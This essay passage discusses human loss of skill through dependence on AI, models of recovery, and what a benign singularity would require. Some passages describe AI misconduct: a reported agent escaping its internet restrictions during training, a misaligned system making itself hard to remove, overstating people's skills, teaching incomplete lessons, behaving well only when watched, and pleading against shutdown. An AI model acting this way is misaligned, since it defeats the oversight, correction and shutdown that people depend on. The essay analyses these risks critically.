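The signs show only how the factors interact and aren't meant for exact calculation. But if people's ability to cope falls towards zero, the risk grows without limit. Most disasters leave much of that ability intact. A flood can destroy a bridge without killing the engineers who know how to rebuild it. A loss of human skill is different because people would need the lost skill to recover.

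### Enfeeblement

Hendrycks and Mazeika use *enfeeblement* for a state in which people have handed so many important functions to machines that they lose their know-how, can no longer govern themselves and depend completely on machines. They list it separately from deception and power-seeking, so it doesn't require AI with bad aims.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, describes the loss of human ability in more detail. In its scenario, people give tasks to AI for convenience. AI makes society faster and more complicated, and the only practical way to manage this is to use more AI. People then have little reason to learn anything, and eventually nobody understands how civilisation works.

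The AI researcher Stuart Russell compares people in this position to "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), which quotes him, argues that the deeper loss would be people's capacity to work out what matters to them and to commit to it together. If that is right, enfeebled people might be able to relearn their old skills but see no reason to.

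E. M. Forster's 1909 short story *The Machine Stops* imagines enfeeblement. People live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. Its designers left full instructions, and their successors each learned a part of them, but "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". When the music develops faults and the bathwater begins to stink, people complain and then get used to it. When their beds stop arriving, the committee in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Finally the Machine stops, and its inhabitants die.

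In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people give up their way out years before the Machine fails. The authorities abolish the respirators needed to visit the surface, and hardly anyone minds because hardly anyone goes. But some people still live there, outside the Machine, and one of the dying characters expects them to carry on. Forster's civilisation ends, but human intelligence survives because one group never came to depend on the Machine.

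### From delegation to dependence

Suppose the controllers at an airport can handle 1,000 flights a day and an AI system can handle 2,000. The airport gives the work to the AI, airlines soon fill the extra slots, and the controllers now mostly watch screens.

People who passively supervise automated systems start to lose their skill. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes them as "out of the loop" because they lose the situational awareness needed to spot a fault and step in. Airline pilots show a similar pattern. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites research by Casner and Schooler in which pilots who had long relied on autopilot kept most of their manual skill, but 38% failed basic tests of keeping track of the flight.

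Next, the controllers become unable to check the AI's work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people who rely on AI advice may lose the ability to recognise when it is inappropriate. In an experiment with 27 radiologists, described by RBC-Ukraine, doctors diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly when a supposed AI gave them the right answer, but less than 20% when it gave a wrong one. In the original study, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), the least experienced doctors had this drop in accuracy, although RBC-Ukraine attributes it to experienced specialists. The most experienced doctors still got about 45% right when the AI was wrong. Their skill gave them some protection, so losing such skill is a concern.

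Finally, switching the system off would be too disruptive for the airport. Going back to human controllers would cancel 1,000 flights a day even if they had kept all their skill, and 1,500 if they had lost half of it. Retraining would prevent only the extra 500 cancellations, because the airport can't handle the other 1,000 flights without the AI. Dependence can therefore become disruptive to undo even where nobody has forgotten anything.

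*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly distinguishes between being technically able to stop a system and having a workable alternative to it. An organisation can keep the legal authority and the physical switch to turn a system off but have no workable way to operate without it. Independent backup systems, rehearsed handovers and experts who still practise all make stopping less disruptive. The airport could also have capped traffic at what its controllers could manage, but it would then have given up most of what it wanted from the AI.

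### Park, Kim and Han's model

Park and colleagues describe this loop with two equations. The first gives the change in human ability *H*, which runs from 0 to 1:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

Here *D* is the share of work that people delegate, α is the speed of learning, and β is the speed of forgetting. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people relearn from nothing. In the second equation, people delegate more whenever the AI's ability, *K*, exceeds their own, and do so faster when others are delegating too.

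In their simulations, human ability falls sharply over a narrow range of *K*:

| Ability of the AI (*K*) | Human ability in the long run |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Park and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 had already passed the critical level of *K*, about 0.85, by March 2023. That date means little, because they estimated *K* from tests such as the bar exam, which covers only a small part of a lawyer's job. Their forgetting rates are also weakly supported, because they fitted each one to a single result. One of those results came from Bastani and colleagues' school experiment, which did not measure forgetting.

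Their most alarming claim is that people who lost nearly all their ability could hardly recover, even if the AI were gone. They estimate that recovery would take about 1/(αε), or 100/α, but their own equation gives a much shorter time. If people stop delegating altogether, *D* is 0 and ability compounds, growing slowly at first and then faster. Solving the equation shows that ability takes about 6.7/α to climb from 0 to 90%, compared with 2.2/α from 50% to 90%. Recovery from nothing is therefore slow but feasible, taking about three times as long as recovery from half.

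In the model, the second equation keeps people dependent. While they are relearning, the AI is still much better than they are, so they start delegating again as soon as they are allowed to. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, calls the decline of human autonomy "irrevocable" and expects a tipping point after which it no longer makes sense to rely on human decisions. People past that point would have no good reason to go back, but they would not necessarily be unable to.

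Park and colleagues were inspired by *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids. Its genome shrank from about 4,300 genes to 580 as its host took over functions it had once performed. The comparison exaggerates the danger to people. A bacterium that loses a gene passes the loss to its descendants, but children whose parents never learned arithmetic are born as able to learn it as anyone else.

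### A profession that stops training

Children still need someone or something to learn from. If a profession of 40,000 people, spread evenly over 40-year careers, stopped taking trainees, it would lose 1,000 members a year to retirement. Half would be gone after 20 years, and all of them after 40.

The loss of a skill could begin before AI can do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025, longer version) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and students stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to take it over. The shortage of skilled people then makes automation more necessary.

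Suppose the profession later wants to rebuild. Each member can train one newcomer at a time, training takes five years with the same teacher, and newcomers can teach as soon as they qualify. Suppose also that the older members have stayed in practice, which is a generous assumption.

| Years without training | Members left | Their average experience | Time to get back to 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
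| 10 | 30,000 | 25 years | 5 years |
| 20 | 20,000 | 30 years | 10 years |
| 30 | 10,000 | 35 years | 20 years |
| 34 | 6,000 | 37 years | 35 years |
| 35 or more | 5,000 or fewer | 37.5 years or more | Never, without another way to learn |

The last chance to restart training comes five years before the last member retires, because after that nobody stays long enough to finish training a successor. Later delays also lengthen the recovery more than earlier ones, and waiting from year 30 to year 34 adds 15 years to it. The average member becomes more experienced every year, so a hospital or ministry that judged the profession by the quality of its current staff might see no problem until very late.

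In practice, the deadline would come sooner because older members would lose some of their skill while AI did their work. Retired members could delay it by returning to teach.

Written records could remove the deadline for much of what a profession knows, but they leave out whatever the people who wrote them didn't know or didn't think to write down. In the 2000s the United States found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its nuclear warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency responsible had kept few records from the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers later made the material again and found that the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance the workers had not recognised, so even perfect notes would have omitted it.

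AI tutors would help even more. They don't retire, and one tutor can teach a million people at once, so a profession could restart in year 50 with no human teachers. Quite possibly, the technology that caused people to lose a skill would also be the quickest way to regain it. But learners with no human expert to consult would struggle to tell a good lesson from a subtly wrong one, especially in fields such as surgery or diplomacy, where mistakes are serious and can take years to show.

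Even without records or tutors, people could in principle start again from nothing, since they first developed mathematics, medicine and engineering with no one to teach them. That took thousands of years, and a delay that long would be terrible, but the loss would not be permanent. As long as people survive with their basic capacities intact, enfeeblement probably becomes permanent only if something also stops them from relearning.

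### Tasmania and northern Greenland

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Joseph Henrich argued that its people, perhaps 4,000 of them, gradually lost several difficult technologies, including bone tools, fitted winter clothing and fishing equipment. He attributed the losses to the small number of people who could learn from one another, not to a lack of intelligence.

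In his model, learners try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most do worse than that person, but a few happen to do better, and the next generation copies them. If *a* measures how far a typical copy falls short, *b* how much copies vary, and *N* the number of learners, then

change in average skill per generation = −*a* + *b*(0.58 + ln *N*).

A skill improves only if the number of learners, *N*, is greater than *e*^(*a*/*b* − 0.58). For an easy skill with *a*/*b* = 5, about 83 learners are enough. A harder skill with *a*/*b* = 9 needs roughly 4,550, so a population of 4,000 would slowly get worse at it.

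Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends mainly on their environment, and that the Tasmanians' technology may have been adequate for where they lived. If they stopped fishing because hunting seals was more productive, giving up the equipment was sensible. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) later argued that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence doesn't support population size as a general explanation. Tasmania is therefore disputed evidence that isolation destroys skills. The mechanism is still plausible, but it depends on how many people learn a skill rather than on the total population. A skill that only 500 people still learned could decline even in a world of eight billion.

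A clearer case comes from northern Greenland. *The Cultural Niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Polar Inuit, who knew how to make kayaks, fish spears and bows. The survivors remembered these tools and badly needed them, but went without them for about forty years. The loss was temporary because Inuit from around Baffin Island had kept the skills, and the Polar Inuit relearned them when that group joined them in the 1860s.

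### What could reverse the loss

Institutions sometimes reverse a decision while there are still people who can teach the old skills. In 2015, the United States Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. It had dropped the lessons some years before, but it could draw on the Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject. In 2023, Sweden's government decided to abandon compulsory digital devices in preschools and to pay for more printed textbooks.

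Professions can also require or encourage unaided practice. In 2013, the American aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, making people do 20% of tasks without AI left them with 92% more ability than in the baseline, and regular AI failures raised ability 2.7-fold. The model's weaknesses make the exact figures uncertain, but the results suggest that people could keep much of a skill and still get most of the benefits of AI.

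Public opposition, which Jedlička expects, could force such measures on institutions that would not choose them. AI companies can also slow down, and in 2026 some did so:

- After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.
- Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August.
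- In September, the Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent had got around its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then suspended other training and testing of its most capable models that involved the use of tools.
- OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. ANI reported that Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

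These decisions show that companies can stop valuable work at short notice, even while competing. They are weaker evidence that people could reverse enfeeblement, because the pauses were voluntary and lasted weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after the September suspension. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September is legally unenforceable, and Donald Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

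The people who ordered the pauses could also still read the evidence of what the agents had done, and they judged it unacceptable. After several decades of delegation, their successors might have to ask another AI system whether anything was wrong.

The pauses also applied mainly to training, testing and release. A company that delays a new model loses money and time, but its customers can keep using the old one. To reverse enfeeblement, people would have to stop using systems that already ran their hospitals, airports and tax offices, and no company or government tried anything like that in 2026.

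### Three conditions for permanence

A loss of human ability becomes permanent if no group keeps the skill, nobody able to act notices the loss in time, and those who do notice cannot withdraw.

**No group keeps the skill.** One country, profession or community that still practised the skill could teach everyone else, as the Baffin Island Inuit did. The Amish will probably know how to farm with horses even if everyone else forgets. No group has a similar reason to keep running a chip factory without AI, so the skills most at risk may be modern ones that require thousands of specialists and expensive equipment.

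**Nobody able to act notices in time.** *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recommends tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and social skills, so that people would see a widespread decline when it began. Such records would help only if someone with authority acted on them. They would also miss a decline in expert judgment. In the profession in the table, that decline could go unnoticed because the staff keep getting more experienced.

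**Those who notice cannot withdraw.** This condition is the hardest to meet with AI that does what people ask, because people could take back one function at a time over forty years while the AI taught them and ran everything else. The main obstacle would be competition, since a country that withdrew alone would fall behind its rivals. That could delay withdrawal for a very long time, but rivals can agree to withdraw together.

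There is one way for a loss to become permanent without all three. *ARCHES* points out that weakened people and institutions might mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. A society that could have recovered in fifty years might never recover if it started a nuclear war or released a pathogen in the thirtieth year.

Misaligned AI would make withdrawal much harder. A system that needs to keep running to achieve its goals has a reason to prevent people from learning to do without it. It could make itself harder to remove, for example by redesigning a power grid so that only AI could run it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds that people may refuse to switch off systems that plead for their lives or imitate dead relatives. A misaligned system could also overstate how well people had kept their skills, or leave gaps in the lessons it taught. Hendrycks and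 Mazeika compare AI that behaves well only under observation to Volkswagen's engines, which reduced their emissions only when regulators were measuring them. Outside engineers caught Volkswagen because they knew how to test an engine, so people who had lost the comparable skills might not catch a misaligned system.

Gradual withdrawal makes it practical to stop relying on an AI that cooperates, but it would give a misaligned one decades of warning. Switching the AI off at once would give it less time to resist, but everything it ran would stop before people had relearned how to run it themselves.

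## What a benign singularity would require, and whether human thought would still matter

A singularity could leave people dependent on AI and still go well by most measures. They might live longer, have more money and give up work they disliked, while machines did nearly all the difficult thinking. Chalmers saw four options for people in a world with AI far beyond their own ability:

- *Extinction*: there are no people.
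- *Isolation*: people have little or no contact with the AI systems, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world.
- *Inferiority*: people and AI systems share a world, and people are the lesser minds in it.
- *Integration*: people become superintelligent themselves.

From a self-interested point of view, extinction is bad. Chalmers expected many people to dislike isolation too, since it would cut them off from progress elsewhere. He suspected that inferiority would be unworkable, because machines would think enormously faster, and that it would make human lives much less significant. Inferiority might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above all else, but he still preferred to be their peer, which requires integration.

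In the long run, he thought, people could match the speed of machines only by uploading their minds from brains to computers. In one version, tiny devices would replace a brain's neurons one at a time. In another, which is irreversible, technicians would freeze the brain, analyse it layer by layer and build a computer model of it.

It is uncertain whether an upload would be conscious, or would be the same person as the original. Chalmers thinks the right causal organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. Others hold that only living things can be conscious. If they are right, a world in which everyone had uploaded would contain no human experience, and this extinction could be mistaken for integration if the uploads behaved exactly like the people they had replaced.

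### Three hopeful pictures

Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* describes a 2030s in which intelligence and energy are abundant and people still "love their families, express their creativity, play games, and swim in lakes". Whole classes of jobs disappear, but people find new work, and the world becomes rich enough to consider policies it couldn't before. Altman says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, and he hopes the jobs of the far future will look just as fake to us and feel just as important to the people doing them.

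He proposes first solving alignment, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failure is the social media feed, which satisfies a user's wish to keep scrolling but overrides what she would prefer on reflection. The second step is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, while keeping any one person, company or country from controlling too much of it.

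Ray Kurzweil's vision depends more on changing people. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045. Altman includes a milder version, in which some people "plug in" to computers through brain interfaces while many others live much as before.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei hoped that AI would defeat most diseases, lift billions out of poverty and strengthen democracy, all within five to ten years. He found it harder to say how people would earn a living. At first they could keep jobs through comparative advantage, by doing the work where machines outperform them least.

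For example, suppose that in an hour a person can cook 10 meals or draw up one design, while a machine can cook 20 meals or draw up 10 designs. Cooking a meal takes the machine as long as drawing up half a design, but takes the person only as long as drawing up a tenth of one. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense to leave the cooking to people. But once an hour of machine time costs $1, nobody needs to pay a person more than 50 cents for 10 meals.

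Amodei expects AI to become that cheap eventually. People might then live on a large basic income, or AI systems might run the economy and give people resources according to standards derived from human values. In either case, most people's income would depend on decisions made by other people or by AI systems. Amodei admits that nobody has worked out a good arrangement.

| Picture | What has to go right | Place of people, in Chalmers's terms |
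|---|---|---|
| Altman | Researchers solve alignment; access spreads widely; society adapts quickly | Inferiority for most, perhaps integration for those who plug in |
| Kurzweil | People can join their minds to computers and survive the change | Integration |
| Amodei | Companies take time to make AI safe; democracies keep control of it; society finds a new way to share income | Inferiority, with AI working on people's behalf |

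### What the hopeful pictures leave open

Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summarises Altman's thesis as "AI is all upside". That is a little unfair, since Altman mentions lost jobs and warns that a small misalignment does great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the same system. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Altman in more detail in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He argues that Altman's prediction that people will still have families and lakes sets a very low bar, because people plausibly had both in 10,000 BCE. He also rejects the comparison with the industrial revolution, because earlier machines were tools that made people more capable, whereas a superintelligence could do both the old jobs and the new ones, except where the work counts only if a person does it.

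Mowshowitz thinks Altman's two steps conflict. If AI systems act on what humanity collectively wants, individual users can't freely direct them. If users can, the systems serve millions of separate aims, and competition among them may lead to gradual disempowerment. Altman answers that users should have a lot of freedom within broad limits set by society. Mowshowitz asks who would set the limits, and why anyone who controlled superintelligence would voluntarily share it.

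There may be no single thing that people collectively want. Three equal groups of voters might have to decide whether AI profits should pay for a basic income (A), public jobs (B) or lower taxes (C). The first group prefers them in the order A, B, C, the second in the order B, C, A, and the third in the order C, A, B. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. No AI, however intelligent, can find an option that beats both others, because none exists. The voters need a procedure they all accept, and agreeing on one is a political task.

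Greater intelligence would also be of limited help with other problems. Amodei points out that errors in predicting a chaotic system grow exponentially, so far more computing power extends a prediction only slightly. If small errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, attributes to five speakers the view that superintelligence would solve existential threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. But governments already know how to dismantle warheads, and they keep them because they don't trust one another. AI might help them verify a disarmament agreement, but they would still have to want one. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) adds that any protection from greater intelligence has to be weighed against the dangers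 that intelligence creates, including AI.

The optimistic scenarios also require time to solve alignment, and there is no agreement on how much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or dangerous agents, but that researchers can now learn a great deal from models' failures. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

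In November, Dario Amodei proposed a law that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, disagreed the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

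Neither "a year or two" nor "many years" comes from a calculation, and nobody has a reliable test for whether alignment is solved. But if Lifland is right, a benign singularity depends on international cooperation that has barely begun.

### Thinking that gets results

In the futures Altman and Amodei describe, and in Singularia, machines outthink people and human thought no longer decides most things. So displacement from most intellectual work can't be enough to make a singularity bad, unless integration is the only good outcome. How much the displacement matters depends on what human thinking is for.

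People value much of their thinking only for its results, and they gain by handing that thinking to a better thinker. A patient wants the right diagnosis and cares little whether a doctor or a machine finds it. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and faster research from any source might have saved him.

### Deciding how to live

People also want to make some decisions themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that AI might leave people "puppeted", with a system watching everything they do and telling them exactly what to do and say. They might have good lives by ordinary standards, but no freedom or pride in what they achieve. He thinks this could happen through normal business incentives, with everyone's apparent consent.

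People can govern themselves without being the best thinkers. Most voters know less about economics than finance ministry officials but can still decide what they want from the economy. A benign singularity could work similarly if people chose the aims, left the methods to AI and could still take decisions back.

AI could also influence the aims it is meant to serve. A system that understands a woman well enough to serve her long-term interests could probably change them too. If it persuades her to leave her job and move abroad, and she is later glad she went, it isn't obvious whether it served her interests or changed them. Amodei proposes that AI should serve people's interests in a way that thoughtful people would endorse. But that test requires people who still think carefully and whose opinions the AI has not already shaped.

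Human judgement therefore has a role that a better thinker can't simply take over. An AI meant to act on what people want needs people to form views about what they want. If they stopped, it could follow only their earlier opinions or its own guess at what they would have thought.

### Catching the machine's mistakes

Human thought could also protect people from an AI's mistakes. Whether it helps depends on how often the AI errs and how good the reviewer is. For example, a reviewer might catch half of an AI's mistakes but wrongly overrule 2% of its good decisions. If the AI gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, she corrects 50 and spoils 18, so she prevents more errors than she causes. If it gets only 10 wrong, she corrects 5 and spoils about 20, so the AI would do better alone. She breaks even when the AI's error rate is just under 4%.

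Mowshowitz thinks this has arguably already happened in parts of medicine, where doctors may make diagnoses worse when they reject an AI's opinion. But some mistakes do much more harm than others. Even with the more accurate AI, her review is worthwhile if each mistake she catches would have done more than about four times the harm of each one she introduces. The case for keeping people in charge is therefore strong for decisions that could start a war or can't be undone, but the case for having them check every invoice is weak.

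These figures assume that the AI's mistakes are unintentional. A misaligned system would try to choose harmful actions that the reviewer would miss, so her success rate on ordinary errors would be a poor guide to whether she could stop it. She would need to understand the work well, and preferably have tools that don't depend on the same AI. In a benign singularity, people could let many skills lapse, but it would be risky to lose the skills needed for this review before anyone knows how to verify an AI's goals.

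### Thinking for its own sake

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* considers the objection that intelligence is valuable even if it does nothing for survival, because it makes understanding, moral reasoning and the experience of beauty possible. On this view, a person who works out a proof gains something she would not gain by owning a machine that can print it.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks how far such goods could fill a life in a "solved world", where technology does everything practical better than people can. He distinguishes two levels of redundancy. In *shallow redundancy*, people no longer need jobs, but they can still spend their time keeping fit, studying and raising children. In *deep redundancy*, even these activities lose their practical purpose. A drug keeps the body fit without exercise, and a robot may be a better parent. A machine puts knowledge straight into the brain,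 so someone who studied only to acquire knowledge would have no reason to study.

Bostrom thinks a good deal would remain. Pleasure and rich experience don't depend on being useful, and people can do things for enjoyment. They can also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into a hole without carrying it there. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Some purposes also depend on other people. If a man's friend wants a poem written by him, a machine can't satisfy that wish by writing a better one.

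Amodei makes a similar point from ordinary life. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them. He enjoys getting faster at cycling up a mountain, although somebody else is much faster.

Chess supports this. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and 25 years later the website Chess.com had more than 100 million members, who play each other without computer help. Mowshowitz describes a brief period when a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone, before the person stopped adding anything. In top-level correspondence chess, where the rules allow computers, nearly every game now ends in a draw. He concludes that chess survives because players stay "fully unplugged", and for the same reason he doubts that people will merge with AI.

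His chess example is better evidence against partnerships than against integration as Chalmers imagined it. A chess player with a laptop still has an ordinary brain that slows the computer down, but someone who became superintelligent would not have that limit. People might also want to merge to understand more, even if it never made them useful to an employer. But Amodei worries that efforts to make people smarter might also make them more unstable or power-hungry.

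Go is a more mixed case. Professionals improved by learning from AlphaGo, but Lee Sedol, the champion it defeated in 2016, retired three years later. He said that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. Being surpassed by a machine is little loss to Amodei's cyclist, who was never going to be the fastest, but a greater one to someone whose life's work was to be the best.

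Research differs from both games because its purpose lies outside the activity. Chess players can ban computers from a tournament and still have a contest, but a mathematician who wants to be the first to know whether a conjecture is true can't be once a machine has published a proof. She can ignore that proof and work out her own, but this makes research more like a game. Some mathematicians would be content with that, and others would feel they had lost their vocation.

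Governments would have to decide how seriously to take such losses. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) contrasts a basic income, which replaces lost wages, with a job guarantee, which makes more sense if work gives people a kind of meaning that nothing else can. The job guarantee is awkward for liberals who think the state should stay neutral about what makes a life good.

Games and hobbies could make people happy without keeping them able to govern themselves. A population of enthusiastic chess players might not know whether its AI-run courts were fair. So even if *Deep Utopia* solves the problem of meaning, some people would still have to think seriously about public affairs, whether or not they enjoyed it.

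### Worthy successors

Some people don't think a good outcome requires human survival. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the event. The idea is older than today's systems. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) cites the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who argued that humanity should make room for superintelligent beings.

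Successionists, who support machines succeeding humanity, argue that if human lives are valuable because of consciousness, understanding, love and creativity, and not human DNA, then machines might have the same value. Machines might even have more of it, since they could think more deeply and live in places where people can't. Successionists also compare the transition to one generation giving way to the next, since parents usually hope their children will surpass them. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction.

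A successor might even be morally better than people. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. Chalmers notes that if Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion could also cause a "morality explosion". Chalmers himself leans more toward David Hume's view that a perfectly rational being could have any values.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the machines would be conscious. Nobody can measure this, so highly intelligent systems that feel nothing might replace people. If experience is what makes a life valuable, this would be among the worst mistakes possible, and no people would be left to correct it.

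Even if the machines were conscious, that wouldn't mean people should disappear. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who spoke at the symposium, argued that AI could remain a tool that helps people flourish. People and conscious machines might also live alongside each other, which would add the machines' good lives without taking away anyone else's. Deliberately ending humanity would differ from children succeeding their parents, because that happens one family at a time and doesn't normally require the parents to die early. It would also wrong the people who didn't agree to it, however happy their successors were.

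The successor view also requires alignment. An AI that filled the galaxy with paperclips would replace humanity, but few successionists would call it a worthy successor. Building an AI that valued understanding or love would require much the same control over its goals as building one that valued people, so anyone who could build the first could probably build the second.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains the view's popularity psychologically. The prospect of replacement is easier to bear for someone who thinks people are cruel and irrational and that life is mostly suffering. This may be true of some believers, but it doesn't show that their view is false. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* raises the more practical concern that such a movement could persuade people to let AI set humanity's goals. Later generations who disagreed might be unable to take back that control.

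### The two cases side by side

A loss of skill or knowledge makes a singularity non-benign only if it costs people their say, their survival or their chance to flourish.

| Premise | Benign singularity | Non-benign singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI ability | Far beyond people, with time to test systems before relying on them | May be no greater, but often too fast to test |
| AI goals | Include people's welfare and their right to decide | May leave no place for people, or serve only a few of them |
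| Human say | People choose the main aims and can refuse, while AI handles most details | People may keep formal powers that change nothing |
| Individual skill | Many skills lapse, but enough people can judge results and catch grave errors; with integration, ability rises | Too few people may be able to tell whether AI serves them well |
| Shared knowledge | Machines know far more, but people renew what they need to govern themselves | May run down, or become something only machines can use |
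| Option to reverse | People can take functions back at a bearable cost | People may be unable to withdraw, or may not notice that they should |
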